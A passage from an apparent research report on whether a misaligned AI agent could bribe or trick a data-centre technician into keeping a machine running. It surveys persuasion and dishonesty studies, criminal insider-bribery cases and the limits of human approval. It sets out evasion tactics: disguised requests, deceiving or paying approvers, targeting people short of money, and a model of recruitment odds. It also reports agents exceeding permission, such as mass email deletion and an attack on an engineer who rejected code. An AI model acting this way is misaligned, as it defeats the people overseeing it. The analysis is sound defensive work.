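Leib, Köbis and colleagues used this method to test whether AI advice corrupts people. For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), they had 395 people write advice for or against cheating and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write similar advice. Other participants read advice from a person or from the model before reporting their rolls. The final version, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), reports that advice to cheat made people less honest, whether it came from a person or from GPT-2, but that advice to be honest didn't make them more honest.

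GPT-2's writing was very weak by the standards of 2026, so the success of its advice suggests that some participants needed an excuse to cheat more than a good argument. But the die task already tempted them by paying them to lie. The experiment measures how easily advice can persuade someone to cheat when they stand to gain, so it applies better to a technician who has already thought about taking the money than to one who hasn't.

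Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the reverse case, in which people instructed a machine to report die rolls for them. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could give the machine a general goal, such as maximising profit. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to state the lie explicitly. This is evidence about how owners might misuse agents, and it makes Krook's example of a user who simply asks for "lots of money" more plausible.

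The researchers also compared how people and machines responded to someone else's dishonest instructions. In one version, human agents fully carried out instructions to cheat 42% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The human figure is more relevant to recruitment. Most people didn't fully comply with an openly dishonest request, even though it concerned only a die roll, which gives an AI a reason to disguise its request as innocent.

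### Taking orders from an AI manager

People may tolerate treatment from an AI manager that they would resent from a human one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people worked in a video game under a human manager, a human manager with AI advice, or one of two AI programs. Those with an AI manager accepted lower pay without losing motivation. The AI programs only evaluated work by fixed rules or a decision tree, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond to a language model that can bargain.

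People seem to respond differently when the order is unethical. In experiments by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, cited in *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), employees were more likely to follow unethical instructions from a human supervisor than from an AI one. An agent might therefore get cheap labour while openly an AI, but do better by posing as a person when it wants someone to break a rule. The technician's relationship with the agent is also weaker than the relationship in either experiment, because the agent is a stranger paying for favours rather than a supervisor.

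### Whether it matters that the requester is an AI

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with gpt-5.6-terra, which always argued for one side. They varied only what people learned about the model.

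| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the AI label added almost no information. The experiment therefore can't show how someone would react on discovering that a supposed human was a machine. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues comes closer to testing this. It found that conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a person. Telling people about the source also made no difference to cheating in Leib and colleagues' experiment.

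Disclosing AI use can matter when people are judging the person behind a project. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that Kickstarter projects did worse when their creators disclosed using AI, possibly because backers thought less of the creators' competence. But the requests for money came from humans rather than an AI.

Knowing the chatbot's purpose halved its effect, which is more encouraging for defenders. An agent acting against its owner wouldn't tell people its purpose, but an employer could warn staff that strangers may offer money for small favours inside the building. Such a warning might work similarly. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice about one conversation, and people may stop paying attention to a general warning.

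People are also poor at telling whether they are dealing with a human. In Maier and colleagues' study, only 64% of those who consulted a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. A technician who suspects that a client is an AI may have no way to be sure.

### A week of messages

The experiment that most resembles the technician's case is a study of romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days and believed that both were people. One was a university employee, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

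The AI got 46% of participants (about ten people) to comply, and the human got 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. The two partners recommended different apps, so some of the gap may reflect the apps' appeal. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left early, mostly for lack of time or interest, and counting them as refusals would lower the AI's rate to about 31%.

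Even with these weaknesses, the result suggests that an AI can keep up a false identity for days and then get a stranger to do something. Content filters might not help much. Three popular filters flagged none of the conversations of this kind that the researchers tested, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. The invented agent's early requests to the technician would look harmless too.

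### From volunteers to a technician

All these experiments differ from the data-centre scenario in ways that affect how many people comply.

| In most of the experiments | In the scenario | Likely effect on compliance in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Complying costs a few pence or a minute | It could cost a job or lead to prosecution | Lower, if the technician sees the risk |
| Researchers pay people to take part | The technician can ignore the message | Lower |
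| People can assume that a study is safe | A stranger offers no such assurance | Lower |
| Complying earns nothing extra | The agent pays | Higher |
| The agent has to persuade whoever is assigned to it | It can look for the most willing person | Higher |
| Contact lasts minutes | Contact lasts two weeks | Unclear, as both trust and suspicion can grow |

For a technician who knowingly helps, the most important difference from the experiments is probably the risk of losing the job. If that loss would cost $50,000 and the favour pays $99, the favour is a bad bet for anyone who thinks the chance of getting caught is above 0.2%. Participants who gave away part of a £1 bonus took no such risk, so evidence about people who do has to come from real bribery cases.

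An unwitting accomplice doesn't make this calculation, because the job looks routine. The phishing and app experiments are a better guide to how that person would act, since their participants also didn't know the real purpose of the request. But a technician is better placed than those participants to notice an odd request.

An effect is also different from a success rate. If a conversation raises petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, that is the increase over the share of people who would have signed without it. The same conversation might have no effect on a request that almost everyone finds unacceptable.

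The experiments provide the least evidence about people reporting a request rather than just refusing it. A participant who keeps a £1 bonus has nobody to warn, but a suspicious technician can call security. Similarly, the student in the UK incident warned the maintainer, who then refused the malicious code.

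## Crime records of people paid by strangers for access or sabotage

Unlike volunteers in experiments, people in criminal cases have risked their jobs and their freedom, and court papers and company filings sometimes record how much money it took to persuade them. Humans, not AI systems, organised all of these schemes. But like the agent in the invented example, the organisers often had money, were far away and needed someone with access.

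### Planted equipment at AT&T

In the summer of 2012 Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, used the alias Frank Zhang to contact an AT&T call-centre worker in Bothell, Washington, through Facebook. He offered the worker large sums to secretly unlock phones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. AT&T subsidised its phones or sold them in instalments, and locked them to its network until customers had met their contracts. Fahd could sell the unlocking to customers who wanted to leave early.

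At first the workers Fahd bribed entered the unlocking requests themselves. Prosecutors describe what followed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018). In April 2013 two workers installed software that gathered information about AT&T's network, and each received $11,000. Fahd used the information to build a program that unlocked phones on remote commands, and had the workers install it. AT&T found the program in October, and several workers left after the company's investigators approached them.

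About a year later, Fahd recruited replacements and began using hardware. He sent a router by courier from Dubai to one of his contacts, who gave it to a second contact to connect inside AT&T's building. That same month he had ordered payments of $4,000 and $1,000 to the two contacts. The bribes for planting equipment continued until about September 2017.

The router case is the closest recorded parallel to the technician's favour, since a distant stranger paid for a small physical act inside a company's premises. An agent with a few thousand dollars could have afforded it. However, at least one of the two had already worked for Fahd for more than a year, so $5,000 is a poor guide to what a first favour would cost. Fahd also relied on in-person payments, which software can't make alone. His partner flew from Pakistan to deliver cash, and one of the bribed workers travelled to Dubai to collect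 a payment.

These workers knew they were helping with a crime. They may not have known who "Frank Zhang" was, but he had them set up sham companies to receive the money, which legitimate pay would not have required. Prosecutors said the bribes totaled more than $1 million. One person received $428,500 over five years, or about $86,000 a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019).

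AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and put its loss at $201.5 million. Police in Hong Kong arrested Fahd in 2018. He pleaded guilty to one conspiracy charge, so the account of the router was never tested at trial. A US judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison, and courts ordered the bribed workers to repay about $877,000.

### Coinbase's support staff

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that someone had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customer data. Coinbase (2025) told regulators that its monitoring had already detected these workers accessing customer accounts without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them immediately. But it connected the incidents to a single campaign only after receiving an email demanding money. Dismissing a bribed worker doesn't necessarily reveal who paid the bribe, so if the company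 in the invented example caught the technician, its agent might still be running.

Criminals used the stolen data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over cryptocurrency. The data did not include passwords or the keys to customers' wallets. The theft affected 69,461 people, according to a filing with Maine's attorney general cited by LexisNexis. Coinbase estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

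The best evidence on price comes from a lawsuit against TaskUs, a company that supplied some of the support staff. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports the plaintiffs' lawyers' allegations that workers in the Indian city of Indore received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and that one worker sometimes took 200 photographs a day. That would be $40,000 a day, so one of the figures is probably too high or applied only briefly.

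TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who had stolen data. It blames a broader criminal campaign that also affected Coinbase's other suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. Both sides have an interest in how widespread the bribery appears.

The writer Molly White notes that Coinbase's overseas support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. If so, one $200 photograph was worth at least two weeks' pay. For a technician earning $60,000, the same share of a year's salary would be $2,400. The invented AI agent could afford only one or two favours at that price, so it has a reason to keep the technician unwitting and the payments small.

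The support workers presumably knew that they were selling private records, but it is less clear whether they knew how the buyers would use them. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest in India of a former support agent (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). Coinbase refused to pay the ransom and offered $20 million for information about the criminals instead.

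### The Tesla employee who reported a bribe

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to a Tesla employee in Nevada whom he had met years earlier. He then flew to the United States, drove to Nevada and spent a few days socialising with the employee before asking for help installing malicious software (Fortune, 2020). Kriuchkov's associates would distract Tesla with a separate attack while the employee installed it. The group would then steal data and threaten to publish it, hoping to extort $4 million.

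The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) reports an offer of $1 million, to be paid after the malware was installed. Butler Eagle's *Failed Tesla hack ends in Russian's expulsion* (2021), a news report of the sentencing, puts the offer at $500,000. Both sums are much larger than any single payment listed in the AT&T indictment.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, the employee told Tesla, and Tesla called the FBI. Agents monitored Kriuchkov's later meetings with the employee and arrested him in Los Angeles that August. A judge sentenced him to ten months, nearly all of which he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825. He also faced deportation.

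The risk of losing a job can't explain this refusal, because $1 million would more than cover the loss even if dismissal were certain and cost the employee $50,000. The employee may have feared prison, doubted that the money would ever come, or been honest. Kriuchkov asked for trust up front, whereas the invented agent pays for each favour as it goes.

Kriuchkov's request was also obviously criminal, while Fahd began by asking for something his recruits already did every day for legitimate customers. People may be less worried by a modest request that resembles their normal work than by an offer of a very large sum for something unusual, although two cases are too few to show this.

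### Arson ordered over Telegram

Kriuchkov travelled across the world to meet one employee, but Russian-linked handlers in Europe have often avoided such trips by hiring people over the messaging app Telegram for surveillance, vandalism and arson.

In March 2024 a fire damaged a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held goods bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young Englishman, had arranged it for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after making contact over Telegram. He stayed away and had other men light the fire. British prosecutors charged Earl under national security law, but charged those men only with arson. A judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison in October 2025. In effect, Earl acted as Wagner's recruiter, and the men he recruited did not need to share his reasons.

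Two months after the London fire, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors linked the attack to Russian military intelligence and said its organisers had promised €10,000 and a used BMW. A court sentenced him to three years and four months. In 2023, a Polish court convicted 14 members of a network that had spied on railway lines carrying aid to Ukraine. Their handlers had recruited them over Telegram and reportedly paid them in cryptocurrency.

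These cases show that a remote client can pay strangers to do serious physical damage. They are weaker evidence that a client can buy access, because an arsonist can attack a building from outside. Someone hired this way could damage a data centre, but would have much more trouble finding one particular machine inside and keeping it running.

### Hosting laptops for North Korean workers

Other recruits did keep machines running for a distant client. North Korea sends computer specialists abroad to take remote jobs at Western companies under false names, which earns the government money despite sanctions. A company that hires one mails a laptop to an American address. Someone there has to plug it in, connect it to the internet and install software that lets the real worker use it from overseas.

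Christina Chapman took part in a North Korean IT worker scheme from her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme involved 309 US companies and 68 stolen identities, and that investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She also shipped 49 devices overseas. *Arizona woman in North Korean IT workers scheme sentenced to 8.5 years* (Gerut, 2025) reports that a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help. That was about 1% of the $17.1 million in salaries the scheme obtained.

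Some hosts earned far less. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men who lent their identities to overseas workers and installed remote-access software on laptops.

| Host | Minimum earnings | Ordered to forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 |
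| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 |

The forfeitures add up to about $1.28 million, which matches the salaries the companies paid, so Phagnasay had to forfeit nearly 200 times his reported minimum earnings. Travis was on active duty in the US Army at the time, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. A few thousand dollars was very little pay for risking these penalties, which suggests that the men underestimated the risk, the seriousness of what they were doing, or both.

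Such hosts vary in how much they know. These three allowed false claims about their experience on job applications, so they must have known that they were deceiving employers, but they may not have known that the workers were North Korean. Gerut writes that a defector who once did this work told Fortune that the Americans involved had "no idea" whom they were dealing with. A person can therefore knowingly help with a small fraud without realising that it is part of a much larger operation. In the same way, a technician might accept that a favour breaks a rule without suspecting that the request came from an AI system.

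A client can use a middleman to find hosts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, Oleksandr Didenko, from Kyiv, paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers in their homes and managed as many as 871 false or borrowed identities. He was sentenced to 60 months. An AI system that hired such a middleman would get a ready-made network of homes and helpers.

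The business has continued despite these prosecutions. In October 2026 US authorities charged 14 people, searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 computers (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The FBI reported that the workers now also pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests for them, and that they look for people short of money. CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted the investigation, expected the raids to have limited effect.

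Laptop hosting resembles the last two steps of the invented scenario more closely than any of the bribery cases does, because the physical act is leaving a machine on for months. But the hosts worked at home, with no guards or colleagues around, on computers that employers had posted to them. A laptop also can't run a leading AI model, which needs specialised servers like those in data centres.

### Who can reach a machine in a data centre

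Many people have a legitimate reason to enter a data centre. Technicians replace parts, electricians and cooling engineers maintain the building's equipment, and manufacturers send their own specialists. If several companies rent space in one building, their staff may visit too. Customers can also ask the building's technicians to restart a server or move a cable, a service known as remote hands.

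That service could make a bribe unnecessary. If the invented agent could submit requests through its company's account, the technician would be doing ordinary work for a real customer. The main protection is a list of people allowed to make such requests, and it fails if the agent is on the list or can impersonate someone who is.

Operators usually combine several controls. They check the identity, work history and criminal record of staff before hiring them. Visitors who lack clearance have an escort. Card readers and cameras record who enters each room, and work orders list what each person should do there. A two-person rule prevents anyone from working alone on the most sensitive equipment.

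Vetting would probably have passed the invented technician, who had done nothing wrong before the agent's first message. The same is true of many real insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, reports that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. Strict vetting can also give criminals a reason to buy the identity of someone who has passed it. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a 62-year-old defence contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026 after letting others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, with limited success.

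Martin and Mercer therefore want employers to keep checking people after hiring them, by using software that detects unusual behaviour and giving colleagues confidential ways to raise concerns. They also call the research on insiders "flimsy", and many established practices have little evidence behind them. It would be unwise to estimate how much risk any of these controls removes.

An escort doesn't help against a technician with a valid pass. A log would record the visit, but technicians enter server rooms all the time, so the entry would look suspicious only if someone compared it with the work orders and found no job that explained it. This check would catch an unwitting accomplice as easily as a knowing one.

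The two-person rule is the strongest obstacle to a bribe. Suppose 5% of technicians would accept one. If the operator pairs them at random and they decide independently, the chance that both accept is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if one technician tries to recruit the other, and 30% would agree when a trusted colleague asked, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Fahd paid early recruits to identify other workers who might take bribes. The rule also protects less against deception, since a convincing fake work order could fool both people.

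RAND, an American research organisation, treats bribery as a realistic threat to AI companies. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists bribing staff among 38 ways an attacker might steal a model, and recommends giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. The report is about outsiders stealing a model, which is usually harder than leaving a server on. A company could follow much of its advice about protecting the model's files and still fail to notice a machine that should be off.

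There seems to be no well-documented public case of a stranger bribing a data-centre technician to connect a machine or keep one running. This is only mildly reassuring, because operators have little reason to publicise such a case, and Martin and Mercer warn that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it.

An AI agent may itself be an insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that US government agencies should test and monitor AI models much as they vet and monitor staff, because models now have authorised access to sensitive files, networks and people. Most existing rules define an insider as a person. Training based on those rules might warn a technician about outsiders but not about messages from the company's own software.

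### How an AI system differs from these criminals

Kriuchkov spent about six weeks on one employee. In the same period, an AI system could write to hundreds of people, remember what each had told it if it kept good records, and wait for one of them to need money. It would lose almost nothing by dropping anyone who seemed suspicious. But more conversations create more opportunities for someone to report it, and a single report ended the Tesla plot.

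North Korea's workers are backed by a government. Ten of the people named in the October indictment were in China, where American police can't easily reach them, and the operation has the staff and money to replace what it loses in a raid. An AI system acting against its owner would have no such refuge unless it had already copied itself elsewhere. Fahd's scheme ran for about five years with no known state backing, so such protection helps but isn't essential.

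Loyalty to a cause doesn't seem essential either. Some people who carry out sabotage for Russia may sympathise with it, but the AT&T workers and the laptop hosts appear to have acted for money. Loyalty may matter more after an arrest, when it gives a person some reason to stay silent. A technician who took a few hundred dollars from a stranger has good reason to show investigators the messages.

A criminal can also frighten people in person, which an AI system can't do, though it could partly make up for this by paying people to do it. The FBI reports that North Korean workers have sent paid helpers to intimidate companies face to face. Threats can also work remotely, since a technician who has already broken a rule for money may fear exposure enough to do it again.

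Nobody can calculate a success rate from these records, because they contain only schemes that the authorities discovered. They leave out bribes that nobody noticed, which makes recruitment look harder than it is, and offers that people ignored without telling anyone, which makes it look easier. The contractor's case includes a count of almost 100 applications, but it measures how often employers accepted a false candidate, not how often people accepted a bribe.

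The records are more informative about how long people can do such work before they are caught. Most of the organisers and helpers in these cases were eventually arrested or dismissed, but often long after they had done the work. AT&T took up to six months to discover the unlocking program on its network, and bribed workers later planted equipment there over almost three years. The agent in the invented example needed its machine to go unnoticed for only a month.

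## Studies of human approval as a safeguard

AT&T, like most employers, could not check everything its workers did on its network. Companies can check an AI agent much more closely, because software can hold each action until a person approves it. The human in the loop should catch mistakes and unauthorized actions before they take effect, and be able to stop the system if it still misbehaves.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

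The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies can skip this double check where the law considers it disproportionate.

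None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for that group were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports.

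An agent that orders supplies and pays small bills would probably not count as high-risk even then. Article 14 also deals only with the people who oversee a system, so it does not cover a technician who only gets messages from one.

### How well people check a machine's advice

Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in settings such as aviation, people miss problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they also follow its incorrect advice.

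*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An agent that behaves well for weeks before making a bad request could benefit from the same kind of trust.

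Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered error-free ones.

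Other studies found weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts dropped a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. This can't be compared with the mammogram results, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result and were paid to finish quickly, so they may exaggerate how careless a professional approver would be.

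In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more of the AI's errors when they had to supply a correction for each one they flagged. An approver who refuses an agent's request often faces similar extra work, because someone still has to do the task.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 of these policies from around the world and uses such evidence to argue that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Police in London, for example, thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. When judges in the United States override algorithms, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Green also objects that oversight rules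 create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems and leave front-line staff with the blame.

Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms seems too broad given the later results from experts, but the demand for evidence is reasonable. Much of Green's evidence concerns software that makes predictions or recommendations. Approving an AI agent's actions is a different task, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how people do it.

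### How often people approve an agent's requests unread

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

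An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

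Surveys suggest that the testers weren't unusual. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may be reluctant to admit this even in an anonymous survey.

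Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't seem to make people review their actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

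People outside the software industry have similar trouble, and they approve some small payments they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass or add $12 of travel insurance. Some may have liked the idea, and the money wasn't real, but an agent could pay a technician if its supervisor tolerated unrequested payments in the same way.

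Yan also tested whether people did better by setting rules in advance. Participants could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four areas, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group that reviewed each action one by one.

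Careless approval has already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information for anyone to judge it, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

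Other figures suggest that people still pay some attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Experienced users let the agent run without approval more often but also interrupt it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. People may be better at judging a few important decisions than hundreds of small ones.

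### The agent that deleted a researcher's emails

Sometimes an agent doesn't wait for approval. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent to her main email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that Hannah Fry's team used for Cass. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

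Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue sent the AI system messages telling it to stop, but they had no effect. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger counts the case as evidence that rogue AI already exists. But Dataconomy reports that the much larger inbox triggered a technical process that removed her safety instruction. If so, the agent had lost the instruction rather than decided to defy it, and we can infer little about its motives from the case.

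Yue's case is better evidence about how to build an approval step. She was paying attention and knew more about the risks than almost any user, but like Mona's operators in Stockholm, she relied on an instruction to the agent. If her email software had required her to press a button before it deleted anything, that safeguard would still have worked after the agent lost the instruction.

### Three ways approval can fail

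Even if the company in the invented example had required a manager to approve every payment, however small, the plan could have succeeded in three ways.

| Failure | In the invented example | Would a better approval screen help? |
|---|---|---|
| The approver is inattentive | The manager clicks "approve" on a $99 payment without reading it | Yes |
| The agent deceives or pays the approver | The manager believes a false invoice or takes a share of the money | Hardly |
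| Someone who was never an approver does the decisive act | The technician keeps the machine running as an unpaid favour | No |

There is good evidence that better screens help inattentive people. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, which gave deliberately wrong advice half the time. Some of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating, from three other AI models, of how reliable each recommendation was. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. A payment screen could similarly highlight a recipient the company has never paid. The company could also test its approvers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request they should refuse.

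A deceived manager may read every word on the screen. The amount, the date and the technician's name would be accurate, and only the reason for the payment would be false. The agent supplies that reason, so a clearer layout would only make the lie easier to read. Anthropic designed its automated check with this danger in mind. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. In Anthropic's tests, the check did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the output of its tools. A manager could likewise ignore the agent's explanation and look for a matching work order, but that requires another source of information rather than a better screen. A better screen also wouldn't stop a manager who has taken a bribe from approving the payment.

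The technician never sees an approval screen. The company's rules might require consent for everything the agent does with its own tools, including sending email, but they don't cover what the recipient does next. This failure is the hardest to prevent by improving approval, because the act that matters doesn't look like an action of the AI system.

People do sometimes stop a determined agent. In the UK incident of July 2026, the maintainer, whose approval the agent needed, refused the malicious code. The maintainer had advantages that a manager facing hundreds of requests lacks, including only one proposal to consider, code that anyone could inspect and a warning from a student. But the case shows that an approver with time and outside help can resist deception, even though the 97% approval rate might suggest otherwise.

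Refusing can also cause trouble for the approver. Krueger describes another agent that published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. An approver who expects something similar might find it easier to say yes.

### The odds of finding an accomplice

In the earlier calculation about reporting, the agent could contact any number of people. A data centre has a limited staff, so a more realistic version caps the number of approaches at *n*.

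Let *p* be the chance that a person agrees to help and *q* the chance that the person reports the approach, which again ends the attempt. For the agent to succeed with the *k*th person, the first *k* − 1 people must all have ignored it, which has probability (1 − *p* − *q*)^(*k* − 1), and the next must agree. Adding up *p* × (1 − *p* − *q*)^(*k* − 1) for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives

P(success) = *p* / (*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*n*)

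The fraction is the chance that the first person to respond agrees rather than reports, and the rest is the chance that anyone responds.

If the plan needs two accomplices, both must agree before anyone reports. The fraction then applies twice, and at least two people have to respond:

P(two accomplices) = (*p* / (*p* + *q*))² × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*n* − *n*(*p* + *q*)(1 − *p* − *q*)^(*n* − 1))

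The table shows the results for an agent that approaches up to 50 people, 2% of whom would agree. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured *p* or *q* for technicians.

| Share of people who report | Chance of finding one accomplice | Chance of finding two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 26% |
| 2% | 44% | 15% |
| 20% | 9% | 0.8% |

If nobody reports the agent, it can keep asking and will probably find someone who agrees, even though 98% of people refuse. If 20% report it, persistence hardly helps. Its chance of finding someone is 8% after ten approaches, and another 40 add less than a percentage point.

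The formula assumes that people respond independently and are all equally likely to agree or report. Staff talk to one another, so one suspicious technician may alert a whole team. But an agent could improve its odds by choosing people who need money, or by having its first accomplice recruit the second, as Muhammad Fahd did at AT&T, and then the figures for two accomplices would be too low.

As the UK incident showed, one report may not end the attempt. If 20% of people report but only one report in ten reaches somebody who can stop the agent, *q* falls from 20% to 2%, and the agent's chance of finding one accomplice rises from 9% to 44%. An employer that encourages staff to report strange messages but doesn't investigate them would lose most of the benefit.

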